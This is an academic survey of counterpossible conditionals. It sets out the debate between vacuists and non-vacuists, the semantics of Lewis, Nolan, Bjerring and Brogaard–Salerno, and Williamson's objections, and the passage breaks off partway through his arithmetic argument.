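# Impossible worlds and the truth of counterpossible conditionals

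## Counterpossibles and the dispute over whether any are false

A counterfactual is a conditional of the form "if A were the case, B would be the case", where A is the antecedent and B is the consequent. People use counterfactuals to work out what would have happened if things had been different, for example that the train would have run on time if it had not snowed last night. Usually the antecedent could have been true. A counterpossible is a counterfactual whose antecedent could not have been true, whether for logical, mathematical or metaphysical reasons. Kocurek's survey *Counterpossibles* gives a metaphysical example: "If water were hydrogen peroxide, life would not exist." On the usual view, water could not have had a different chemical make-up, because a liquid with a different make-up would not have been water.

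Philosophers disagree about whether any counterpossible is false. Vacuists hold that all counterpossibles are true, while non-vacuists hold that some are true and some are false. Although vacuism is rather hard to believe at first, it has been the orthodox position for half a century, largely because it follows from the theory of counterfactuals that Robert Stalnaker published in 1968 and David Lewis in 1973.

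### The standard truth condition

Stalnaker and Lewis both work with possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could have been, and the actual world is one of them. Some worlds resemble the actual one more than others do, and the most similar are the closest. The Stalnaker–Lewis truth condition then runs:

"If A were the case, B would be the case" is true exactly when B is true at all the closest possible worlds where A is true.

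To judge the sentence about the train, we consider the worlds without last night's snow that are otherwise most like the actual world, and check whether the train is on time there. Which similarities count depends on the conversation. Lewis discussed what Julius Caesar would have done if he had been in command in Korea. It is true that he would have used the atom bomb if the speakers have modern weapons in mind, but true that he would have used catapults if they are thinking of the army he actually had.

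This condition makes any conditional with an impossible antecedent true. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes tried repeatedly to square the circle, which means constructing, with straightedge and compass, a square equal in area to a given circle. No such construction exists, and mathematical truths hold at every possible world, so there is no possible world where Hobbes succeeds. The set of closest worlds where he succeeds is therefore empty. A conditional beginning "If Hobbes had squared the circle" would be false only if that set contained a world where the consequent fails, so the conditional is true, and it stays true if its consequent is replaced by the negation. Logicians call a generalisation vacuously true when it is true only because it has no instances, which is where vacuism gets its name.

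The result does not depend on how one states the theory. Lewis's more careful version allows for worlds that get closer and closer without end, and it has a separate clause that makes a counterfactual true when there are no antecedent-worlds. Stalnaker added a single absurd world where everything is true and assigned every impossible antecedent to it.

### Conditionals that seem false

The best-known problem for vacuism is a pair of sentences that go back to Daniel Nolan's 1997 work: "If Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in the mountains of South ...", and the same sentence with "would not have cared". Vacuists must accept both. In *Williamson on Counterpossibles*, Berto, French and colleagues (2018) consider the first plainly false, since the children would not have known. Non-vacuists usually keep the truth condition but drop the word "possible" from it. If there are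 also impossible worlds, which represent ways things could not be, then Hobbes succeeds at some of them, and at the closest of these the children still do not care.

Another example comes from intuitionistic logic, a rival to classical logic that does not accept the law of excluded middle, the principle that every statement is either true or not true, as valid without restriction. Brogaard and Salerno (2013), in *Remarks on counterpossibles*, consider the claim that if intuitionistic logic were correct, excluded middle would still hold everywhere. They count this claim false by the definition of intuitionistic logic, and they take its antecedent to be impossible on the assumption that classical logic is necessarily correct. But Kocurek points out that someone who keeps the actual, classical meanings of "not" and "or" can hear a conditional of this sort as true, because each statement in the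 imagined situation is true or not true in our sense of the words, whatever the intuitionists there might say. The Hobbes pair is better evidence because it doesn't allow such a shift in meaning.

Brogaard and Salerno also argue that vacuism makes bad arguments look good. In one example, a graduate student believes that he would have refuted Fermat's last theorem if it had been false. His advisor disagrees, because there is no way to know which counterexample would have refuted it. When the student suspects prejudice against people without doctorates, the advisor replies that even if he finishes his degree, it will still be false that he would have refuted the theorem if it had been false. According to vacuism, that counterpossible is true, so the advisor's reply implies that the student will never finish.

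1. Necessarily, Fermat's last theorem is true.
2. So it is impossible for the theorem to be false.
3. So, by vacuism, if the theorem had been false, the student would have been able to prove it false.
4. If the student finishes, it is not the case that if the theorem had been false, he would have been able to prove it false (the advisor's remark).
5. So the student will not finish, by 3 and 4.

The reasoning contains no mistake, except possibly at step 3. A vacuist can still respond by denying step 4, but then the advisor's remark could be true only if the student is going to fail, which is awkward because the remark sounds like ordinary good sense. The story is also a problem for a popular way of softening vacuism. Some vacuists hold that counterpossibles are literally trivial and that speakers use them to hint at something more interesting, much as one says "if you lose, you lose" to mean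 that losing is no disaster. Kocurek objects that such hints tend to disappear when one denies the sentence. "It's not the case that if you lose, you lose" sounds terrible, whereas denials of counterpossibles sound fine, and the advisor's remark contains such a denial.

### An example from computability theory

Intuitions about Hobbes or an imaginary student may not impress someone who values the simplicity of the standard theory. Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, therefore looks for false counterpossibles in an established science. Computability theory is the study of which problems an algorithm can decide, in the sense of always giving the right yes-or-no answer after finitely many steps. Three problems that no algorithm can decide are the validity problem (which sentences of predicate logic are logically valid), the halting problem (whether a computer given a certain input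 will ever stop) and arithmetical truth (which sentences of arithmetic are true). Jenny compares two conditionals:

- If the validity problem were decidable, the halting problem would be decidable too.
- If the validity problem were decidable, arithmetical truth would be decidable too.

Jenny takes it to be true that if there were an algorithm for the validity problem, there would be one for the halting problem, and false that if there were an algorithm for the validity problem, there would be one for arithmetical truth. Both conditionals are counterpossibles because, on the orthodox view, abstract objects such as algorithms exist necessarily or not at all, so if there is no algorithm for the validity problem, there could not have been one.

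The difference between the two conditionals matters to the science because of reducibility. Textbook writers explain this relation in counterfactual terms, saying that one problem reduces to another if we could solve the first given a method for solving the second. Under vacuism, every undecidable problem would reduce to every other, and the theory of reducibility would have nothing to study. Jenny appeals to "philosophical humility," arguing that philosophers should not use a theory of conditionals to dismiss the subject matter of an established discipline.

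A vacuist might reply that the textbook sentences are loosely worded claims about necessity. Jenny objects that a claim that A necessarily implies B stays true when one adds further conditions to A. But the sentence "If the validity problem were decidable, the halting problem would be decidable but arithmetical truth would not" is true, and it becomes false when one adds to the antecedent that arithmetical truth is decidable. Another reply is that the textbook sentences are really about oracles, imaginary devices that supply the answers to one problem so that a machine can try to convert them into answers to another. Mathematicians do prove their results with oracle machines. But Hartley Rogers, in a standard textbook, tests the oracle definition against cases of reducibility that readers already find intuitive, and Jenny infers that readers must have some grasp of reducibility before they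 learn about oracles.

Dohrn, in *The Counterpossibles of Science Versus the Science of Counterpossibles*, doubts that any of this commits the science to false counterpossibles. Rogers never explicitly denies a conditional like the one about arithmetic; Jenny does. Dohrn argues that the textbook procedure requires only that the conditionals seem true or false in the right cases. They will if people accept a conditional when the standards of the field supply an argument from antecedent to consequent, and reject it when those standards supply only an argument to the opposite conclusion, in either case without asking whether the antecedent is possible. There is a procedure for turning answers to the validity problem into answers to the halting problem, but none for turning them into answers about arithmetic. That difference is enough to sort the cases correctly, even if all the conditionals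 are true.

Dohrn does not take a side on vacuism. His argument protects the theorems, which mathematicians state and prove without counterfactuals, but it protects the textbook explanations less well. If "A reduces to B" means that A would be decidable if B were, then vacuism makes the explanation false of the cases it is meant to illustrate, even if readers find it useful.

### The arguments for vacuism

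Lewis briefly gave two reasons for his verdict. One was that a person faced with a supposition nobody can seriously entertain may shrug and say: "If that were so, anything you like would be true!" This argument is weak, because people evidently do entertain some impossible suppositions, and Hobbes devoted considerable effort to one. The reaction could also support the opposite conclusion. If it means that anything *might* happen if the impossible occurred, then on Lewis's own account of "might", there is no particular thing that *would* happen, and all counterpossibles are false.

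Lewis's other, more serious reason is that a counterfactual ought to be true whenever its antecedent logically implies its consequent, and a contradiction logically implies everything. Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, spells out the two principles behind this. The first is that, for any A, if A were the case, A would be the case. The second is that whatever follows logically from something that would be the case would also be the case. If A is a contradiction, every statement C follows from it in classical logic, so if A were the case, C would be.

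Berto and colleagues reject the principle that if C follows logically from A, then C would be true if A were, in cases where A is impossible. Anyone who keeps both this principle and classical logic has to agree that if 2 were both equal and not equal to 3, it would be both raining and not raining. Berto and colleagues can also explain why the principle is tempting. A logic teacher who has just derived C from A will naturally say "so if A were true, C would be", and in that conversation the worlds that obey the laws of logic count as closest. Other conversations use other standards of closeness. Suppose a mathematician fails to prove her conjecture, which is in fact false, and so misses promotion. Her colleagues may truly say that she would have been promoted if she had proved it. They are holding fixed how the department makes its decisions, so a derivation of some absurdity from the conjecture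 would be irrelevant.

Lewis's argument covers only logical contradictions. Someone could accept it and still deny that every conditional beginning "If water were hydrogen peroxide" is true. Williamson considers this position unstable, because anyone persuaded by the apparently false counterpossibles about Hobbes will also be persuaded by apparently false ones about logic.

Williamson's own case rests on the simplicity of the standard theory. He assumes that the truth of a counterfactual depends only on which possible worlds make A true and which of those also make B true. If A is impossible, both sets are empty, whatever B may be, so all counterpossibles must have the same truth value. But "if A were the case, A would be the case" is surely always true, so all counterpossibles are true. The argument shows that vacuism does not depend on the details of Lewis's formulation. A non-vacuist will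 deny the opening assumption, since on that view impossible worlds matter too. Williamson recognizes this, but objects that it would be strange for speakers to have acquired a conditional that works one way almost all the time and quite another way when the antecedent is impossible. Berto and colleagues consider this a minor drawback. In their semantics, impossible worlds make a difference only to counterfactuals, and counterfactuals with possible antecedents obey the same rules as before, provided every possible world counts as closer than any impossible one.

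Williamson has a stronger argument from mathematical proof. To show that there is no largest prime, one can argue that if p were the largest prime, p! + 1 (the product of all whole numbers from 1 to p, plus 1) would be prime, because no prime up to p divides it. It would also be composite, because it is larger than p, and it is absurd for a number to be both. These conditionals are counterpossibles, and a theory of conditionals ought to make them true. But non-vacuists allow that arithmetic can fail at impossible worlds, so they have to explain what entitles them to assert these conditionals. Berto and colleagues again appeal to context. People following a proof, they say, hold ordinary arithmetic fixed, while people discussing whether there might be a greatest number do not. Williamson replies that a conclusion as absurd as "p! + 1 would be both prime and composite" should then push listeners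 into a context where arithmetic is no longer fixed, yet the proof still sounds perfectly good. Non-vacuists have no worked-out account of why the context does not shift. Vacuists still have to explain how conditionals that would be true with any consequent can mark real steps in a proof.

### Williamson's explanation of the intuitions

Even with a strong theoretical case, vacuists must still explain why so many counterpossibles seem false. Williamson blames a heuristic, or mental shortcut, that works well in ordinary cases. People judge a counterfactual by supposing the antecedent, asking whether the consequent holds under that supposition, and applying the answer to the whole sentence. As a result, once they accept one of "if A, B" and "if A, not B", they reject the other. When the antecedent is possible, this never leads them from a true conditional to the rejection of another true one,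 but when it is impossible, it does. On his account, people picture Hobbes at his desk, conclude that the children would not have cared, and reject the opposite conditional without considering whether the circle can be squared.

Williamson compares this with "Every dolphin in Oxford has arms and legs". The sentence sounds false, but if Oxford has no dolphins, it is true by the standard logic of "every". He also cites psychological evidence that people treat two conditionals as inconsistent when they have the same antecedent and contradictory consequents.

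Berto and colleagues test the rule on cases where it ought to apply. "If it were raining and not raining, it would be raining" and the same sentence ending "it would not be raining" both seem true, although by the rule a person who accepts one should reject the other. "If it were raining and not raining, it would be Tuesday" and the same sentence ending "it would not be Tuesday" both seem false, although by the rule a person rejects one only after accepting the other. They add that the only reason to think people judge the conditional about indifferent children before the one about caring children is the need to save vacuism.

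The pair about rain is a weak objection to Williamson, who uses examples of the same form to show that even non-vacuists must regard the rule as fallible, and who allows that people can override it on reflection. The pair about Tuesday is a stronger objection because there is no accepted conditional to apply the rule to, although someone who hears the example on a Tuesday may accept one. Kocurek worries more generally that if people can override the heuristic whenever it gives the wrong prediction, it is difficult to see what would count as evidence against it. The heuristic also doesn't explain why some philosophers who know that the circle cannot be squared, and who have no trouble with the example about dolphins in Oxford, still find the sentence about the caring children false.

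Torza (2026) defends vacuism, the view that all counterpossibles are true, but disputes Williamson's claim that the method of supposing the antecedent is bound to go wrong with them. Torza attributes the difficulty to a background assumption about how people evaluate pairs of mutually inconsistent statements. If that is right, a vacuist need not hold that the ordinary way of judging counterfactuals fails whenever the antecedent is impossible.

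## Nolan's semantics and how lawless impossible worlds may be

Anyone who extends the Stalnaker–Lewis truth condition to impossible worlds has to say which impossible worlds there are and how close they are. Nolan (1997), in *Impossible Worlds*, admits a wide range of them and leaves their closeness largely to the judgment of speakers. He is interested in disputes where at most one side could be right. Set theorists disagree, for example, about the axiom of foundation, which among other things rules out sets that are members of themselves. If mathematical truths are necessary, one side believes something impossible. Yet both sides can agree that if the axiom were false, there would be a set of the kind it forbids, and 1 would still not equal 2.

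Nolan thinks it is a mistake to accommodate such reasoning by weakening logic so that a contradiction no longer entails everything. People can ask what would follow if any given law of logic failed, even the law that "A and B" entails A, so a logic that held in every situation they can reason about would have almost no laws left. He keeps classical logic for possible worlds and deals with impossibilities entirely through conditionals. He holds that for every proposition that cannot be true, there is an impossible world where it is true.

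### The model

A model, as Nolan defines it in his appendix, has five parts:

- a set of possible worlds;
- a set of impossible worlds;
- a set of propositions;
- a function that surrounds each world with nested spheres, which are sets of worlds one inside another, so that worlds in a smaller sphere are closer to the one in the middle;
- a valuation, which gives each proposition a value at a world: true, false, both or neither.

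At a possible world every proposition is either true or false and never both, and "A and B" is true exactly when A is true and B is true. Impossible worlds have no such constraints. "A and B" can be true at one of them while neither A nor B is, because the valuation assigns the compound a truth value independently of the values of its parts. An argument is valid if its conclusion is true at every possible world where its premises are true. Impossible worlds play no part in that definition, so the logic remains classical.

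Nolan first adapts Lewis's truth condition:

"If A were the case, B would be the case" is true at a possible world exactly when either no sphere around that world contains an A-world (a world where A is true), or some sphere contains an A-world and "A ⊃ B" is true at every world in that sphere.

Here "A ⊃ B" is the material conditional, which in classical logic is false only when A is true and B is false. The clause about there being no A-world is the source of vacuous truth. If the spheres together include every world, as Nolan recommends, this clause no longer applies, because every impossible A is then true at some world.

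This version can make "if A were the case, A would be the case" false. "A ⊃ B" is a compound, so it can have any value at an impossible world, whatever the values of A and B. An impossible world where "A ⊃ A" is untrue could therefore lie in the smallest sphere around the actual world. Nolan fixes this by looking at A and B separately, requiring that at every world in the sphere either A is not true or A and B are both true. "If A, A" then cannot fail, because at each world A is either true or not true, even where it is also false.

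### Three worlds where Hobbes succeeds

Suppose that Hobbes squares the circle at three impossible worlds. At the first, he keeps the result secret and everything else is much as it actually was. At the second, sick children in the mountains of South America take an interest. The third is the "explosion" world, where every proposition is true. Nolan considers the explosion world one of the most absurd situations conceivable, and the secret world much more like our own. The world with the interested children comes between them because, besides the mathematical impossibility, it involves an inexplicable change in children who had never heard of Hobbes. As the spheres around the actual world widen, they therefore include the secret world first and the explosion world last.

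| If Hobbes had squared the circle, ... | Consequent true at the secret world? | At the world with interested children? | At the explosion world? | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the sick children would not have cared | yes | no | yes | true |
| the sick children would have cared | no | yes | yes | false |
| everything would have been the case | no | no | yes | false |
| Hobbes would have squared the circle | yes | yes | yes | true |

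The smallest sphere that contains any world where Hobbes succeeds contains only the one where he succeeds in secret. The children don't care there, so the first conditional is true. The second would be true only if some sphere contained at least one world where he succeeds and the children cared in every such world in it. No sphere meets this condition, because any sphere large enough to include the world where the children care also includes the secret one. If the two worlds were equally close, both conditionals about the children would be false.

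The model takes the ordering of the worlds as given. For this ordering, Nolan relies on people's implicit sense of which similarities matter, which he thinks is better than their ability to state which ones do. He is unsure of the details and suggests that a world where later mathematicians never proved the construction impossible might be even closer.

### Inferences that fail and inferences that survive

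Nolan's semantics allows counterexamples to Lewis's principle that if A entails B, then B would be true if A were. In classical logic a contradiction entails everything, so the claim that an electron in a distant galaxy both has and lacks negative charge entails that all Australians vote for the Greens. But Nolan considers it false that if there were such an electron, all Australians would vote for the Greens. Nobody would know about the electron, and even discovering it would do little to raise environmental awareness.

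Nolan compares this with ordinary counterfactuals. From the facts that he is in a room and that the room is not moving, it follows that he is not falling past the window. It does not follow that he would not have fallen if he had jumped out, because those facts would then have been different. Similarly, the law that contradictions entail everything would have to fail if there were a contradictory electron. Nolan admits that the analogy is loose, since a law of logic is not just another premise.

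Combining two consequents and drawing a conclusion from them also becomes invalid. Nolan supposes that exactly two things were the case: that there was a red rose and that there was a red apple. There would then be a red rose, and there would be a red apple. But it would not be the case that some flower was the same colour as some fruit, because that would be a further thing. The example still works even though the antecedent must also be true at the world, which makes at least three things true there. A world can include the rose, the apple and the claim that only two things are the case, and still include nothing about matching colours.

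This failure bears on Williamson's argument from the proof that there is no largest prime. The proof combines "p! + 1 would be prime" and "p! + 1 would be composite" into a single conditional. On Nolan's semantics, this step is not valid by its form alone. It is safe only if "and" behaves normally at the closest worlds where there is a largest prime.

Modus ponens, the inference from "if A, B" and A to B, still holds. It needs only the assumption of weak centering, which says that no world is closer to the actual world than the actual world is to itself. The actual world therefore belongs to every non-empty sphere around it. If "if A, B" is true because of some sphere, then B is true at every A-world in that sphere. The actual world is in the sphere, so if A is actually true, B is too. One can also infer not-A from "if A, B" and not-B. For example, if pi would have been rational had Hobbes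 squared the circle, and pi is not rational, then Hobbes did not square the circle.

Inferences that are not strictly valid can still be reasonable. If a person would become rich by proving pi rational, one can safely infer that she would own more than five dollars' worth of property, because the mathematical impossibility is unlikely to affect personal finance. Nolan points out that people already reason this way with ordinary counterfactuals, where "if A, B" and "if B, C" usually but not always support "if A, C". Knowing when such a step is safe takes judgment. He concedes that the shortage of general rules may limit the theory's "algorithmic usefulness" to an extent, since the truth of a conditional depends mainly on which worlds are closer.

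What remains is useful for arguing about theories one thinks impossible. Naive set theory, which allows a set for every description, is inconsistent, so by classical logic it entails every claim, including that Nolan is a radioactive motorcycle. Nobody would hold its defenders to that claim, but they are committed to a set of all the sets that are not members of themselves, because there would be such a set if their theory were true.

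### The Strangeness of Impossibility Condition

Most counterfactuals have possible antecedents, and lawless worlds should not affect whether they are true. Someone who says that he could not walk if he had no legs is ignoring worlds where walking is a kind of mathematical operation and he can do it without legs. Nolan therefore suggests the Strangeness of Impossibility Condition, according to which every possible world is closer to the actual world than any impossible world is. When an antecedent is possible, the closest worlds where it is true are then all possible, and the conditional behaves as it does in the standard theory. It also follows that no counterfactual with a possible antecedent and an impossible consequent is true.

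Nolan doubts that people always judge this way, and he hesitates to endorse the condition. He imagines an admirer of the logician Kurt Gödel who trusts Gödel's mathematical intuition so completely that she says that if Gödel had believed Fermat's last theorem to be false, it would have been false. She also believes that the theorem is necessarily true. Gödel could have believed it false, so under the condition the closest worlds where he does are possible worlds where he is mistaken, and her conditional is false. But she seems to find a world where the theorem fails less bizarre than one where Gödel makes that sort of mistake. She may, however, mean only that Gödel's opinion would have been a good reason to doubt the theorem. Nolan raises the same worry about another of his examples, in which people say that if intuitionistic logic were successful in science, it would turn out to be correct.

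The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* (2009) gives an example that does not depend on evidence. A world just like ours, except that one man's T-shirt is both white all over and black all over, seems more familiar than a possible world with radically different laws of physics. That is a good objection if closeness means overall resemblance. Berto and colleagues prefer to think of the closest worlds as those where the antecedent is true and other things are equal. They argue that if we start from a possible world and change only what a possible antecedent requires, we should expect to reach another possible world.

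They need the condition to answer an objection of Williamson's about names. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name Venus. Williamson regards this argument as plainly valid: if the rocket had continued on its course, it would have hit Hesperus; Hesperus is Phosphorus; so if the rocket had continued on its course, it would have hit Phosphorus. Non-vacuists such as Berto and colleagues cannot call it valid by its form, because they want "If Hesperus had not been Phosphorus, Hesperus would not have been Phosphorus" to be true and "If Hesperus had not been Phosphorus, Phosphorus would not have been Phosphorus" to be false. The two conditionals differ only in which name comes first in the consequent.

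Berto and colleagues reply that the argument about the rocket has an unstated premise, that the rocket could have continued on its course. If it could have, then by the Strangeness of Impossibility Condition the closest worlds where it does so are possible, and Hesperus is Phosphorus at every possible world. Williamson also holds that swapping names should matter only in constructions about how people represent things, such as "Alice believes that". Berto and colleagues answer that it can matter elsewhere, for example in claims that one fact holds in virtue of another.

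The reply about the rocket depends on the condition. A non-vacuist who gives up the condition because of Gödel's admirer has to argue case by case that no impossible world is among the closest. Even with the condition, people who do not know whether an antecedent is possible do not know whether they may swap names inside the conditional. This hardly matters for conditionals about rockets, but it could matter for those about an unproved mathematical conjecture.

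### How much logic impossible worlds obey

Nolan's principle provides a world for each impossible proposition. That does not by itself show that every law of logic fails somewhere, because a law such as "A and B, therefore A" relates two different sentences. Graham Priest, one of Berto's co-authors, has two stronger principles, which he calls the primary and secondary directives. The primary is that every sentence holds at some world and fails at some world. The secondary is that for any two different sentences, there is some world where one holds and the other does not.

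The secondary directive implies that there is a world where "A and B" holds and A does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it does not guarantee a world where A and B both hold and "A and B" does not, since that involves three sentences. Berto and colleagues use a broader version, which allows any set of sentences to hold at a world without any further sentence holding there. Under this version, the only inference that never fails is the one from A to A. A counterexample would need a world that both represents A and does not represent A, and that world would itself be a contradictory object.

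The best reason for going this far is that students in a class on alternative logics can ask what would happen if any given rule failed, and reach sensible answers. If what happens at certain worlds makes conditionals about a rule's failure true or false, there must be worlds where the rule fails.

Francesco Berto and Mark Jago take a similarly liberal view in their 2019 book, also called *Impossible Worlds*. They identify worlds with sets of interpreted sentences, and they do not require impossible worlds to be consistent. They put these worlds to many uses besides conditionals. "If Obama is human, then Obama is human" and "7 + 5 = 12" are true at exactly the same possible worlds, but they do not mean the same thing, and an impossible world where only one of them is true can account for the difference. The book has a similar account of why it seems true that if Obama had had different parents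 he would have had different DNA, and false that he would have been a coat hanger. (On a common view, nobody could have had different parents.)

In *Impossible Worlds*, a review of the book, Hill (2020) doubts that the conditionals call for impossible worlds. People may judge the pair about Obama by asking whether a causal law connects the antecedent with the consequent, and there is one for parents and DNA. For mathematical examples, they may ask whether they can easily see how to deduce the consequent from the antecedent. Hill offers these rules only as fairly plausible conjectures. They have an advantage over Williamson's rule, since a person can use them to reject a conditional without first accepting its opposite. But Hill expects a logician who knows Euclid's proof to agree that if there were finitely many primes, Obama would have been a coat hanger. Yet Nolan, who works with classical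 logic and knows that everything follows from a contradiction in it, rejects conditionals of this kind.

Most believers in impossible worlds give them the same nature as possible ones. If possible worlds are sets of sentences, impossible worlds can be inconsistent or incomplete sets, which can describe a round square without anything being both round and square. Lewis took possible worlds to be concrete universes like our own, and a concrete universe containing a round square would make a contradiction true. Hill also prefers concrete possible worlds, because he thinks that people seem to see concrete situations rather than sets of sentences. He concludes that there are no impossible worlds. But the two kinds need not be alike. Berto proposed in 2010 that possible worlds are concrete and impossible worlds are sets built out of them.

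Complete lawlessness causes difficulties when philosophers use impossible worlds to model belief. On the usual approach, people believe whatever is true at all the worlds they have not ruled out. If those worlds are all possible, people believe every logical consequence of their beliefs, which nobody does. If they can be any worlds at all, the model is hardly more informative than a list of the sentences a person believes. Jago therefore proposes that a rational but limited thinker leaves open only possibilities and impossibilities that are not obvious. Such a thinker may leave open that Fermat's last theorem is false, but not that 0 is 1. Jago's account of what is obvious relies partly on proofs, and it is not clear that the length of a proof is a good guide to how obvious its conclusion is. His limit applies only to the worlds a thinker leaves open, so more absurd worlds can still exist,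 just as the explosion world can exist without affecting what we say about Hobbes.

### Bjerring's argument against maximal worlds

Some non-vacuists, including Brogaard and Salerno, want impossible worlds to be as complete as possible worlds. They take each world to be a maximal set of sentences, which means that for every sentence the set contains either that sentence or its negation. Bjerring, in *On Counterpossibles*, argues that worlds of this kind give the wrong verdicts about alternative logics. He proves that every maximal inconsistent set contains at least one of these combinations:

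- a sentence and its own negation;
- a conjunction and the negation of one of its parts;
- two sentences and the negation of their conjunction.

If intuitionistic logic were correct and "A and B" were true, A and B would each be true, since intuitionistic logic allows the inference from a conjunction to its parts. Suppose that a single world is the closest one where the antecedent of this conditional holds. Because that world is maximal and inconsistent, it contains one of the three combinations. If it contains both C and not-C, then this semantics also makes it true that if intuitionistic logic were correct and "A and B" were true, C and not-C would both be true. But that conditional should be false, because intuitionistic logic forbids contradictions. It also forbids the other two combinations, so they lead to similar mistakes.

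If several worlds tie for closest, each with a different contradiction, the unwanted conditionals are false, because no particular contradiction holds at all of the tied worlds. But a conditional that should be true is then false as well. Suppose that D and not-D both hold at one of the tied worlds. Then it is false that if intuitionistic logic were correct and "A and B" were true, D and not-D would not both be true.

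The problem is that a maximal set always contains either A or not-A, while intuitionistic logic does not guarantee "A or not-A". A maximal set that obeyed intuitionistic logic would also obey classical logic, so it would not be logically impossible.

Bjerring's argument does not affect antecedents about water or parents, because a world where water is not H₂O can be logically consistent. The argument also assumes that supposing a logic correct means considering worlds whose truths obey that logic. Someone could instead consider a classical world that merely includes the sentence "Intuitionistic logic is correct". Bjerring finds this as unsatisfactory as supposing a law of nature false by considering a world that includes the sentence "The law is false" but where everything still obeys the law.

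Nolan's worlds escape the argument because they can leave a sentence without a truth value. Bjerring objects to such worlds for a different reason. If any set of sentences counts as a world, the worlds themselves don't explain why A should follow from "A and B" when we suppose that intuitionistic logic is correct, and we might as well do without them. He sketches an alternative, without endorsing it, in which every world is deductively closed under some logic, so whatever follows in that logic from truths at the world is also true there. Each logic has its own group of worlds, and these are the closest worlds when an antecedent presupposes that the logic is correct. If B follows from A in that logic, "if A, B" is then true. Brogaard and Salerno had objected that no single weakened logic could handle the supposition that it was itself incorrect. Bjerring can handle that supposition by using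 another logic's worlds, and for stranger suppositions he allows a group of worlds that obey only an extremely weak logic.

Bjerring's alternative restores some of the predictability that Nolan gave up, but partly through a rule about closeness. Someone who believes in lawless worlds could adopt much the same rule by counting as closest the sets of sentences that happen to obey intuitionistic logic. The rule does not help with the Hobbes example in either case, because "if Hobbes had squared the circle" does not presuppose any unusual logic. We still need a reason to count the world where he keeps his secret as closer than the world where the children take an interest.

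## Brogaard and Salerno's account of closeness

Nolan left the ordering of impossible worlds largely to speakers' judgment, but Brogaard and Salerno want a rule for it. They argue that similarity to the actual facts is not enough to determine the ordering.

### Why counting truths fails

Brogaard and Salerno treat worlds as maximal sets of sentences. For every sentence, each world contains either the sentence or its negation, and an impossible world may contain both. The possible worlds are the sets that are deductively closed under classical logic, except for the absurd world, which is closed because it contains every sentence but is still impossible.

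Brogaard and Salerno treat worlds as sets of sentences because the wording of a conditional can affect whether it is true. If worlds were instead sets of propositions made up of the things they are about, "water is not H₂O" and "H₂O is not H₂O" would express the same proposition, since water is H₂O. It would follow that if water had not been H₂O, H₂O would not have been H₂O, which seems false.

The obvious way to order worlds, understood as sets of sentences, gives wrong results. It ranks one world as closer than another if more of its relevant sentences are actually true. Nolan never adopted this measure, but his remarks about similarity suggest it. For example, let XYZ be an imaginary substance that looks and tastes like water. At one world water is XYZ and not H₂O, and at another it is both H₂O and not H₂O. The contradictory world contains one more truth, so it ranks as closer, which makes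 it true that if water had not been H₂O, it would have been H₂O.

Adding a penalty for contradictions would not separate the world where water is XYZ from a world where water is a monkey. Neither contains a contradiction and both contain the same number of falsehoods, so they would be equally close. The conditional "Even if water had not been H₂O, it would not have been a monkey" would then be false.

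Another failure involves paraconsistent logic, which rejects explosion, the rule that a contradiction entails everything. Assume that classical logic is correct, so explosion is valid and paraconsistent logic could not be correct. Now take two worlds that match the actual world except in these respects:

- Keep contains "Paraconsistent logic is correct" and "Explosion is valid".
- Drop contains "Paraconsistent logic is correct" and "Explosion is not valid".

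Neither Keep nor Drop contains both a sentence and its negation, so the penalty makes no difference. Keep contains one more actual truth than Drop, which makes it closer. The account therefore implies that if paraconsistent logic were correct, explosion would still be valid. That is absurd, because a paraconsistent logic is one that rejects explosion.

### The two-step rule

Counting truths ignores the connections between sentences. Anyone who understands the term "paraconsistent logic" can infer, without observing anything, that explosion is not valid if such a logic is correct. Brogaard and Salerno therefore compare impossible worlds in two steps:

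1. The closer world is the one with fewer sentences that are formally inconsistent with the background facts, which are the actual facts that the conversation holds fixed.
2. If the worlds tie on that count, the closer one is the one that preserves more a priori* implications.

Background facts come first because they already affect ordinary counterfactuals. If we hold fixed that nothing lies between a tenth-floor window and the ground, John would be hurt if he jumped. But if we instead hold fixed that John is too sensible to jump without a safety net, he would not be hurt if he jumped.

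For a given speaker in a given context, a sentence P a priori* implies Q exactly when Q is a relevant a priori consequence of P. Brogaard and Salerno do not define "a priori" any further. The asterisk signals that, contrary to common usage, they do not count logical truths as a priori by default. If they did, every sentence, including "Paraconsistent logic is correct", would a priori imply that explosion is valid, and the second step would no longer separate Keep from Drop.

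If the speakers in a conversation do not hold fixed whether explosion is valid or whether paraconsistent logic is correct, the two measures compare as follows.

| | Keep | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Actual truths among the two listed sentences | 1 | 0 |
| Conflicts with the background facts | 0 | 0 |
| Preserves the implication from "Paraconsistent logic is correct" to "Explosion is not valid"? | no | yes |
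| Closer by counting truths? | yes | no |
| Closer by the two-step rule? | no | yes |

Drop is now closer, so it is false that explosion would still be valid. The rule also handles the monkey example, because speakers who know the word "water" can tell without investigation that water is not a monkey.

The rule depends on what speakers can infer, so it offers a way to explain when they may swap two names for the same thing. "H₂O is H₂O" is a priori* for any minimally rational speaker, but "Water is H₂O" is not. So it can be true that if water were not H₂O, H₂O would still be H₂O. But "If Superman had had the same parents as I do, I would have had a brother" seems to stay true when "Clark Kent" replaces "Superman". Brogaard and Salerno say this is because we usually use both names for the same person, so the new antecedent follows a priori from the old one.

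### Williamson's sum

Williamson has an argument that appears to threaten any ordering of this kind. Someone answers "11" to the question "What is 5 + 7?" but mistakenly believes that he answered "13". Non-vacuists will presumably hold that if 5 + 7 were 13, he would have got the sum wrong, and deny that he would have got it right. Williamson thinks these judgments collapse once we follow the arithmetic. Brogaard and Salerno reconstruct his reasoning like this:

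- If 5 + 7 were 13, 5 + 6 would be 12.
- If 5 + 7 were 13, 5 + 5 would be 11.
- Taking away 1 each time, we reach the twelfth step: if 5 + 7 were 13, 5 + (−5) would be 1.
- Since 5 + (−5) is 0, if 5 + 7 were 13, 0 would be 1.

If 0 were 1, then someone who gave 0 right answers would also have given 1 right answer. He would have got the sum both right and wrong, so the non-vacuist could not accept one of the conditionals, that he would have got it right or that he would have got it wrong, and reject the other.

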